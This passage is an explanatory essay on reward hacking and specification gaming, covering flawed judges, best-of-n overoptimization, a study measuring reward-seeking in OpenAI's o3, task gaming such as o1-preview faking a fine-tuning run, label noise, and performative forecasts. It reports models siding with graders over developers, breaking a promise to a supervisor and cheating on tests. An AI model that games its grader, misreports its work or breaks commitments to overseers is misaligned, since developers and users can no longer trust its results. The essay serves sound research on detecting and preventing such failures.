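A judge that makes fewer mistakes isn't necessarily safer to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer directly. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference judge. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained against the direct judges reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. With one reasoning judge, the trained model's rating peaked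 at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the result, and a limited follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive. Still, a test on fixed examples counts all of a judge's errors equally, while a model in training produces new outputs and may learn to favor the kinds that the judge overrates.

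Training the proxy on more data increases the achievable gain only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They chose or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. The best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Over that range, the data grows 500-fold but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises by only about 40%. Their theory also limits the gain by $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, so optimizing harder than the data supports adds risk without benefit.

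An error in the score is an exploitable gap in a given training run only if training finds it, which depends partly on how easy the error is to find by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, reports an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. It took longer to exploit biases less related to the task.

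The review also describes a case in which improving the judge was not enough. During training with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But judges who ignored the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, which suggests that the rubric itself rewarded the wrong things.

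### Three meanings of "actively exploits"

When Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua set apart the proxies that a learner actively exploits, "actively" could mean at least three things.

Exploiting a gap could mean only that gradient descent reinforces a behaviour because it scores well. The optimizer does not have to detect the error, because it moves the parameters towards whatever scores better. On this reading, the hospital model also exploited its labels, since matching them reduced its loss. One can describe supervised training this way by assigning it an implicit reward, but "exploit" then covers every wrong target that a model learns.

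A narrower meaning requires trial and selection: the system produces outputs, receives scores and keeps whatever scored well. Best-of-$n$ does this in a single round. Reinforcement learning does it repeatedly, and in its simplest form follows the gradient

$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[\hat{R}(y)\,\nabla_w \ln \pi_w(y)\big]$$

where $\pi_w(y)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $w$ produces output $y$, and $\hat{R}(y)$ is its score. In practice the trainer estimates this average from outputs the model has actually produced, so an error in the score has no direct effect until the model produces an output that benefits from it. Suppose one output in 10,000 does. A batch of 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of containing one, and 60,000 outputs almost certainly contain one. Once training reinforces that output, the model produces it more often and gets more reinforcement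 for it. This is how the boat came to drive in circles.

Trial and selection can happen without changing a model's parameters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that training, best-of-$n$ sampling and automatic prompt rewriting can all exploit the same flaw. In one production system, a revised prompt copied vocabulary that a judge rewarded. The judge's pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not improve. Wahi also points out that some errors are harmless. If the score is the true quality plus a constant, the ranking is still correct, so selection has nothing to exploit.

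In the strictest sense, exploiting a gap in the signal means that the model itself aims at the score. The boat program's behavior doesn't show this, since the program could have learned to turn left near power-ups without representing points or a reward.

### Models that aim at the grader

A model that tries to please its grader usually behaves like one that tries to do what its developers want, because the grader mostly rewards what they want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. If a model seeks reward in this sense, changing those beliefs should change what it does.

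The researchers changed beliefs by further training on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. Another set reverses the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies ordinary programming tasks, and counted how often each used double quotes. In symbols, with $G$ for the grader, $D$ for the developer and $f$ for the style, the measure is

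$$\text{rate}_f(G \text{ wants } f,\ D \text{ wants not-}f) - \text{rate}_f(G \text{ wants not-}f,\ D \text{ wants } f)$$

A positive number means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The opposing user preference is essential because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotes might conclude that users like them too, and use them to be helpful.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

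In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. After training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time after the first kind of training and 24% after the second. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

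Training two models to cheat on programming tests also made them side more with the grader. Both models came from Redwood Research, a safety research group. For the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

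This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about a grader can affect its behaviour, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen the effect. But the evidence that the effect grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. When the method finds no effect, it is hard to tell whether the model is not reward-seeking or the invented documents failed to change its beliefs.

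The measure doesn't show why a model follows its grader, either. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to keep further training from changing some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model can learn the narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without considering how it is graded, and a reward-seeking model may behave well if its grader is sound. Trial and selection are therefore enough to produce exploitation, even in a model that does not aim at its score.

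### Cheating in training and cheating on a task

Researchers also use "reward hacking" for behaviour that may be unrelated to errors in a training signal. The online essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two phenomena. In misspecified-reward exploitation, reinforcement learning reinforces a behaviour that scores well but that the developers would not have wanted to score well, as with the boat. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task set in a prompt. For example, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After some failed attempts, o1-preview rewrote the script to copy an existing model and add random noise, which imitated the effect of fine-tuning.

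Anyone who sees the transcript can recognize task gaming, but showing that a model exploited a misspecified reward requires knowing what reward it was trained on and what the developers wanted. Højmark and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model in one standard test set-up. We can't tell from that rate alone whether training had rewarded cheating.

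Exploiting the training reward and gaming the task in the prompt often occur together, as when a model in training overwrites the tests that determine its reward, but either can occur alone. A reward model that overrates flattery can teach a model to flatter users, even though the model games no task in the prompt. Conversely, the essay cites experiments in which models learned to game tasks after training with perfectly correct outcome labels, or after training on documents about reward hacking. Correcting the reward would not prevent task gaming that arises in these ways.

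The distinction is less clear for a reward-seeker, which treats earning a high reward as the task and may cheat at it. The essay sets this case aside on the grounds that nobody had yet observed a reward-seeker, meaning a model that values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define the term more broadly, and their results show that some models are reward-seeking to a degree by that definition. Those results don't settle whether any model values reward for its own sake, but they make this case harder to set aside.

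## Are these two failures or one, and how can they be told apart?

Wrong training targets and exploited scores both arise because the designers set up training to optimize something other than what they wanted. Some researchers therefore treat the two as a single failure, and their argument is stronger than it first appears.

### The case for one failure

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's underside, so it learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it. The paper attributes the failure to the specification and not the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do.

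They also count the training environment, including any software bugs in it, as part of the specification. When a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking, the task was misspecified because its designers had made false assumptions about the simulator's physics.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides such cases into those where the reward is flawed and designers should change it, and those where the environment is too loosely constrained and designers should change that instead. But it calls the boundary fuzzy, because reward and environment specify the task jointly. In a hide-and-seek simulation with an endless playing field, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards behind it forever. The researchers fixed this by enclosing the field and penalizing agents that left it. A program playing *Pokémon Red* earned rewards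 for seeing new screens, and it stayed in the starting town watching animated water and flowers. That behaviour depended on the novelty reward, the animations and the fact that the program saw raw pixels, so it is hard to say which was the mistake.

The broad definition also covers supervised learning. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) describes Krakovna's list of examples, which included a skin cancer classifier that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy and a mushroom classifier that relied on the alternating order of edible and poisonous examples.

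The strongest argument for treating these as one failure is that both require a flawed specification and an optimizer. An exploit requires a flaw because, if the score equalled the true worth of every behaviour that training could reach, a higher score would always be a real improvement. Wrong labels, in turn, do no harm until someone fits a model to them. Since a loss is a negative score, both failures consist of maximizing one quantity while wanting another. The perfect-learner criterion for a wrong target doesn't separate them, because a perfect optimizer of an exploitable score also fails. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. On this view, the reward in the boat race was wrong from the start, and the boat's circling only revealed the error.

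Most of the argument for one failure is right, but it shows only that the two failures share a necessary condition. It doesn't show when anyone could have noticed the error or what would reduce the damage. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls a category that covers every kind of training, including pretraining, "unhelpfully broad". The fuzzy boundary that Dharna and colleagues describe also supports the one-failure view less than it seems to, because it mostly separates two kinds of exploitation. The hiders and the Lego arm both learned by trying actions and keeping those that scored well.

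### A wrong label rate and a rare exploit

Two toy cases show how the causes differ. Take the patients from the earlier example, 60% of whom need help although the labels mark only 30%. Let the model have a single parameter $z$ and predict $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the average cross-entropy loss is then $p - 0.3$, so each training step is

$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,(p - 0.3)$$

With a step size of 1, a model that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.45, then 0.41, then 0.39, and it settles at 0.3 however long training runs. The formula does not include the true rate of 0.6. Extra labels only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value of 0.3, which it typically misses by about 0.05 with 100 labels and about 0.0005 with a million.

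For the second case, suppose a language model writes honest answers that are worth 0.8 and score 0.8. Once in 1,000 tries it produces an exploit, which is worth 0.1 but scores 1.0. Someone generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them is an exploit is $1 - 0.999^n$, so the average true value $V$ and the average score $S$ are

$$V(n) = 0.8 - 0.7\,(1 - 0.999^n) \qquad\qquad S(n) = 0.8 + 0.2\,(1 - 0.999^n)$$

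Keeping the best of 4 leaves the true value at 0.797, which is almost no loss. Keeping the best of 1,000 raises the score to about 0.93 but lowers the true value to about 0.36. The scorer is equally flawed in both cases, and only the amount of selection differs.

The remedies therefore differ. Either correcting the scorer or searching less would fix the second case. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-$n$ sampling to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They propose an algorithm that finds the best $n$, given a set of answers whose true quality is known. Training less on the mislabelled patients, however, only leaves the model closer to where it started.

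Another difference is that a wrong target is visible in the data before training, whereas a rare exploit may be nearly invisible until selection has made it common. A hospital that checked 100 patients' labels before training would easily notice that only about 30 were marked as needing help when about 60 needed it. Checking 100 ordinary answers from the language model would have only a 10% chance of turning up even one exploit. But among 100 answers that were each the highest-scoring of 1,000, about 63 would be exploits.

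Real checkers can behave somewhat like the second case. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted maths problems roughly by how many attempts a language model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted answers wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. Two language models used as judges rated only 24% and 13% of the answers in that last group wrong.

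The mechanism isn't quite the same as in the toy case, though. The checker only passed or failed those wrong answers, so they did not outscore right ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains this pattern better. Each attempt is independent, so later ones are no worse in themselves, but a model solves the easy problems within a few attempts. The remaining problems are hard, and an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. When the paper's analysis includes a penalty for accepting wrong answers, repeated sampling soon brings diminishing and then negative returns.

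### Why a rise and fall does not settle it

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls a rising reward combined with falling performance "the signature of reward hacking". This pattern is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a fixed wrong target can also produce it.

Suppose the model of patients' needs happens to start at 0.9 instead of 0.5. On its way down to 0.3 it must pass through 0.6, the correct answer:

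| Prediction | Average loss on the labels | Average loss on actual needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.643 | 0.984 |
| 0.6 | 0.795 | 0.673 |
| 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.865 |

The training loss improved throughout, while true performance got better and then worse. The model exploited nothing, because its predictions did not affect the labels. Stopping at the right moment would have helped, but only because of where the model started. A model that started at 0.1 would have approached 0.3 from below and never reached 0.6.

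An experiment with real images shows an even larger fall. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small neural network on 60,000 handwritten digits after replacing 40% of the labels with random wrong ones. Accuracy on new digits peaked at 96.5% after about five passes through the data and fell to 65.9% by 200 passes. At its peak, the network assigned the true digit to almost all the mislabelled training images, but by the end it reproduced the wrong label for 98% of them.

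The network was overfitting by memorizing individual errors. Its target wasn't wrong in the sense of the toy case, either, because "7" was still far more common than any other label among images of a 7, so a perfect learner asked for the most likely digit would have been right. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) found the same two stages even in a simple linear model, where correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient early in training and wrongly labelled ones dominate it later.

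Networks don't always fit the right labels before the wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on the whole dataset at every step fitted the wrong labels first, both on arithmetic problems and on handwritten digits. So even when wrong labels are the cause, the shape of the curve depends on details of training.

Exploitation also doesn't require the true value to rise first. In the second toy case, all honest answers are equally good, so selection has nothing to improve and the true value falls from the start. Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-$n$ the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That allows four shapes: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline. A developer who sees the first part of a curve can't tell which shape it will have,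 and even the whole curve doesn't identify the cause.

### Four tests

Four questions do better than the curve:

1. Would a perfect learner fail?
2. Would more data from the same source help?
3. Did the system try the behaviour, receive a score for it and keep it because of that score?
4. Can an output change the score in any way other than by matching a label?

Asking whether a perfect learner would still fail separates a faulty specification from faulty learning. The one-failure view is right that a "yes" doesn't tell us which specification failure we have. Asking whether more data would help makes a similar distinction and is often easier to answer, because developers can collect more data and test the model. If a model improves with more examples of the same kind, at least part of the problem came from the sample.

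When a model learns from scored outputs, "more data" means more scores from the same scorer, and Moya and colleagues show why these don't help. Suppose a verifier accepts half of a model's answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are correct. After more training it accepts 80%, but half of those are wrong, so only 40% of all answers are correct, even though the reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. The training log, which contains prompts, answers and verdicts, would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor relying on this log alone can distinguish the two cases, however long the log gets. The result does not apply to a monitor that can work out the answers for itself, because it brings information the verifier did not supply. More human comparisons for training a reward model also add new information, in this case about what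 people prefer, and the earlier experiments found that they reduce the problem.

The question about trying and keeping is the one that identifies exploitation. The exploit in the second toy case won because somebody generated it, scored it and kept it, whereas the model of patients' needs never tried anything. An exploit can also reinforce itself during training, as the boat's circling did, though Moya and colleagues show that other effects can outweigh this.

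Designers can check before training starts whether an output could change the score without matching a label, because that depends on the set-up. If it could, exploitation is possible, but it may not have happened. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may have learned to do so from its scorer or from earlier training on text full of flattery. Telling these apart requires the history of which outputs the model tried during training and which ones were rewarded.

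### One edit, two diagnoses

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool for undergraduates that is an unusually clean case for trying the tests. In it, a program learns to cross a grid of 25 squares. The program normally earns 10 points for reaching the goal in the far corner, loses 10 for falling into a pit, and loses 0.1 for each other move. The round ends when it reaches the goal or a pit. Rewards shrink by 5% for every step of delay, so the eight-move path to the goal is worth 6.38 points at the start.

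Students can edit the rewards. If they change the pit's reward to $R$, the four-move path to the nearest pit is worth

$$0.95^3 R - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) \approx 0.857R - 0.285$$

The pit becomes the better choice once $R$ exceeds 7.774. Jueng trained the program ten times with $R = 5$ and ten times with $R = 20$, and it learned to go to a pit in all twenty runs.

At $R = 20$ the pit is worth 16.86, so a perfect learner would jump in too, and the reward is wrong. At $R = 5$ the pit is worth about 4.0, and a perfect learner would walk past it to the goal. The program didn't, because the pits are closer to the start than the goal is and jumping into one ends the round, so it rarely got far enough to learn the goal's value. Jueng calls this a failure of exploration and admits first misreading it as reward hacking.

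| | Labels too low | Rare exploit | Pit worth 5 | Pit worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a perfect learner fail? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would more data from the same source help? | No | No | Yes, if it covers more of the grid | No |
| Tried, scored and kept? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the output change the score without matching a label? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

More rounds of the same kind might not fix the program at $R = 5$, since every training round ended in a pit. It needs rounds in which it tries other moves. When a program learns from its own behaviour, that behaviour also determines its data, so the question about more data is harder to apply than with a fixed set of labels.

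Jueng is right about the perfect learner in the 5-point pit case, but may be too quick to rule out exploitation. The designers still want the program to avoid pits, and falling into one is worth far less than 5 points to them. The program tried falling into the pit, and training reinforced that behavior because of the undeserved points. With the original penalty, the same method learned to reach the goal. So this case counts as exploitation, even though the best policy under the edited reward is the one the designers want.

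That counts against the one-failure view, which holds that exploitation is just a wrong target plus a strong enough optimizer, because here a stronger optimizer would have fixed the problem. Either better exploration or a corrected pit reward would fix the 5-point case, but at 20 points better exploration would only make the program choose the pit more reliably.

Because the grid has only 25 squares, Jueng could compute the perfect learner's choice exactly. Nobody can do that for a language model, so developers have to approximate the choice by checking some outputs against the truth. Moya and colleagues tried this with a language model whose reward was rising while its correctness fell. They audited some of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training updates, which reversed the trend.

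## Does learning from given labels leave anything to exploit?

The model of patients' needs in the toy example learned a wrong rate from wrong labels, but it never exploited a flaw in its scoring. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that supervised learning in general is safe from reward hacking if it is set up carefully. Dai was writing about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Suppose that during training an oracle's answer goes only to a program that measures its distance from a label, and that nothing can tamper with this program. Then, Dai wrote, reward hacking can't happen. The oracle can lower its loss only by giving an answer closer to the label.

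The answer must not influence the label either. People may read the question to produce the label, but the answer has to stay in a protected system until the program computes the loss. An answer that nobody reads is useless, so Dai's scheme hides only a random sample of answers and trains on those. The oracle can't predict which answers will be hidden, so if it behaves well on those, it should behave well on the others.

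Much of supervised learning meets these conditions by default. For example, when a network classifies old photographs, someone labeled them before the network produced any output.

### How a label enters the update

A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and converts these scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the label is $y$, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each raw score is

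$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ is 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for the rest. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the label is the third. A training step raises the third raw score in proportion to 0.9 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.7 and 0.2. The example tells the learner what the output should have been, and the update moves the model towards one that would have produced it.

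If its outputs were scored instead, the same model would have to produce the third answer before training could reinforce it, and it does so only one time in ten. A wrong label also does damage, but training moves the model towards that label whatever answer the model was most likely to give, so the model doesn't have to produce the error first.

### What the log loss guarantees

Let $q_k$ be the share of labels equal to $k$ among cases that look the same to the model. The expected cross-entropy, or log loss, of a model that reports probabilities $p_k$ is

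$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = \underbrace{-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k}_{\text{entropy } H(q)} + \underbrace{\sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{divergence } D(q\,\|\,p)}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the labels are, and it doesn't depend on the report. The divergence is the KL divergence that also measured how far optimization had moved a language model's answers. It is never negative. Since $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$,

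$$-D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} \le \sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) \le 0$$

where the sums run over answers that actually occur as labels. Both inequalities become equalities only if $p_k = q_k$ for every answer. So the expected loss has a single minimum, at the true distribution of the labels, and this is what makes the log loss a strictly proper scoring rule.

In the patient example, the average loss on the labels was 0.611 for a report of 30% and 0.795 for a report of 60%. The 0.611 is entropy, and the extra 0.184 is divergence. No report can have an expected loss below 0.611.

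Some scores lack this property. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If an event has a 60% chance, reporting 60% scores $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$ on average, while reporting 100% scores 0.6. A model trained to maximize this score would learn to overstate its confidence even with perfect labels.

However, the guarantee concerns only the distribution of the labels, so it doesn't help if the labels are wrong. It also doesn't cover sampling error, optimizer failures or new kinds of input.

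The proof also relies on correct software, because it assumes that the reported probabilities add up to one. If a programming mistake removed that constraint, a model could give every answer a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero on every example. Gradient descent would move the model toward this result because doing so reduces the faulty loss. This is closer to exploitation than anything in the patient example, since the labels are fine and the error is in the scoring, although it involves no trial and error. A developer would probably notice the mistake quickly, but it shows how much Dai's argument depends on the word "secure".

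The entropy term was harmless only because $q$ did not depend on the model's report. If the report can change the outcome, a forecaster can also lower its loss by making the outcome easier to predict.

### The reward hidden in imitation

Some researchers reply that learning from labels does have a reward, and that nobody notices because nobody writes it down. Their case concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model further on demonstrated answers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive the reward as follows. For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model produces answer $y$, and let $y^*$ be the demonstrated answer. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of $\ln \pi(y^*)$, which one can rewrite as an average over the model's own answers:

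$$\nabla \ln \pi(y^*) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\right]$$

Only one term of the sum is nonzero, and in that term the two probabilities cancel. The right-hand side has the form of the policy gradient from reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 divided by the answer's probability if the answer is the demonstrated one, and 0 otherwise. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and describes fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning.

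The algebra is correct, but the division by $\pi(y)$ changes what kind of reward this is. If the model would produce a demonstrated answer only once in 10,000 attempts, in reinforcement learning it would usually have to produce that answer before training could reinforce it. The rewritten formula gives the rare success a weight of 10,000, so the average update is as strong as if the model had produced the answer every time. In practice, the trainer already has the answer and doesn't need to sample it.

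The division also means that the model can't increase its average reward, which is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]/\pi(y) = 1$ for any model that gives the demonstrated answer some probability. The gradient is nonzero only because the formula treats the weight as a constant while the parameters change.

When demonstrations vary, the implicit reward for an answer is its share of the demonstrations divided by the model's probability of giving it. Suppose people give answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, while the model gives each half the time. The reward is then 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. As the model shifts towards A, the reward for A falls. Once the model gives A 70% of the time, both rewards are 1 and the average update is zero. The boat, by contrast, kept earning points for power-ups however often it circled.

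Wu and colleagues see the division as a defect because it makes updates very large when the demonstrated answer is improbable. They cancel it by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's probability. On five mathematics benchmarks, a small Qwen model averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after fine-tuning with the modified loss. The change takes one line of code, and the large gain suggests that viewing fine-tuning as reinforcement learning can be useful.

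*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that the modification creates a feedback loop, in which training concentrates on a shrinking set of demonstrations that the model already finds likely. With 10,000 medical training examples, a Llama 2 model's average score fell from 31.4% to 29.2% under the modified method, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4%. Removing the division thus brings back some of the self-reinforcement that occurs when a model learns from scored outputs, although the model still learns only from answers that someone demonstrated.

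*Confusion around the term reward hacking* objects that such a category is too broad, which is a fair complaint about usage but wouldn't persuade someone who prefers a broad category. A better reason to resist it is that the implicit reward lacks the features that make exploitation a distinct problem. The implicit reward does not depend on what the model tries, and it shrinks as the model produces more of the rewarded behaviour. The remedy for a bad demonstration is to correct it, as with any other wrong label. Wu and colleagues themselves describe the reinforcement learning view as solely a theoretical lens. The comparison with reinforcement learning is stronger when training uses a score to choose which of a model's own answers become its demonstrations, because the model's attempts then affect what it learns from.

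### When a report changes the outcome

A forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to take another road, and a forecast of a bank's collapse can make its customers withdraw their money. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. Such forecasts violate the assumption behind proper scoring rules that the outcome distribution $q$ doesn't depend on the forecast $p$.

Suppose that publishing a probability $p$ for some event makes the event occur with probability

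$$q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6\,p$$

Only one report comes true in the sense that the event then occurs with the reported probability. Solving $p = 0.2 + 0.6p$ gives $p = 0.5$. But this self-consistent report does not have the best expected log score, which is the log loss with its sign reversed:

| Report | Actual probability after the report | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.685 |
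| 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.667 |
| 0.835 | 0.70 | −0.665 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | −0.729 |

A forecaster who reports 80% for events that happen 68% of the time gets a better log loss than one who reports 50% for events that happen 50% of the time. The expected log loss is the entropy of the outcome given the report, plus a penalty for miscalibration. The entropy is 0.627 for the first forecaster and 0.693 for the second, a difference of 0.066, while the first forecaster's miscalibration adds only 0.040.

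In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that this is the normal situation. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a case where another report scores better than the one self-consistent report. They also prove that if the world's response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, a best-scoring report short of complete certainty is almost never self-consistent. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and a quadratic scoring rule, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the probabilities that resulted from it was 0.10.

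Whether a trained model ends up at 0.8 or at 0.5 depends on how it learns. Oesterheld and colleagues divide the slope of the expected score into two parts, which for the log score of a yes-or-no event are

$$\frac{dS}{dp} = \underbrace{\frac{q(p) - p}{p(1-p)}}_{\text{matching the outcomes}} + \underbrace{q'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{changing the outcomes}}$$

At $p = 0.8$ the first part is −0.75 and the second is about +0.83. A search over scores follows their sum, which is positive, so it raises the report past 0.8 to about 0.835. At 0.5 both parts are zero, but 0.5 scores worse than every report near it, so a search that moves slightly up from there continues to about 0.835, or to about 0.165 if it moves down instead. The search can be as simple as publishing 0.5 for a while, then 0.8 for a while, and keeping the report with the better average score. Because the scores are noisy, it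 would take about 2,400 forecasts at 0.8 for the expected advantage to equal two standard errors.

Ordinary training on labels uses only the first part. It takes the recorded outcomes as given and moves the report towards them, so it doesn't exploit their dependence on the model. When a model reports 0.8, the event happens 68% of the time. A model refitted to those outcomes reports 0.68, and the event then happens 60.8% of the time. The next reports are 0.608, 0.565 and 0.539, with each round removing 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5.

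Label-matching can also cause problems when a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's published forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. With the response curve they give, a model that starts slightly below 60% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts slightly above drifts up to 90%. The final forecast is accurate in both cases, but in the second it has helped to make a bank run likely. The two outcomes have the same entropy, so the log score does not favor either.

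A self-consistent report may also not exist. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without that care and a 20% risk with it. A model trained on outcomes never settles on a prediction for them, because high predictions lead to extra care and few deaths, which pull the predictions down until the extra care stops and deaths rise again. A model that optimized its score would settle at exactly 70%. These patients would then get no extra care and 90% of them would die, but any other forecast would be further from the death rate it led to. Training on outcomes therefore performs badly here, but optimizing the score is worse because it consistently leaves these patients without the extra care.

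### Conditional forecasts and competition

A natural remedy is to make a separate forecast for each possible response. Forecasters of an epidemic could predict infections with social distancing and without it. If the forecast affects infections only through the decision to distance, the right answer in each case doesn't depend on the forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that, when one knows only the causal structure, this kind of separation between forecast and outcome is necessary and sufficient for a correct forecast always to exist.

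But a forecaster can still gain by influencing the decision. Hudson takes an example from Othman and Sandholm's work on using forecasts to make decisions. A decision maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision maker takes action 1, and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.693. If the forecaster instead claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance, but is honest about action 2, the decision maker takes action 2. This raises the forecaster's expected score to −0.562. The lie doesn't lower the score because action 1 is never taken, so the forecast for it is never tested.

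Hudson's solution is to make forecasters compete. With two of them, each receives its own score minus the other's:

$$S_1 = s(p_1) - s(p_2)$$

Making the outcome easier to predict raises both forecasters' scores, so the gain tends to cancel out. In the example, if the decision maker uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action, one honest rival is enough for action 1 to be chosen, and the forecaster who claimed 20% loses by 0.223 on average. Hudson proves that when all forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Among symmetric scoring rules, which don't require anyone to specify which outcomes are desirable, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve that result.

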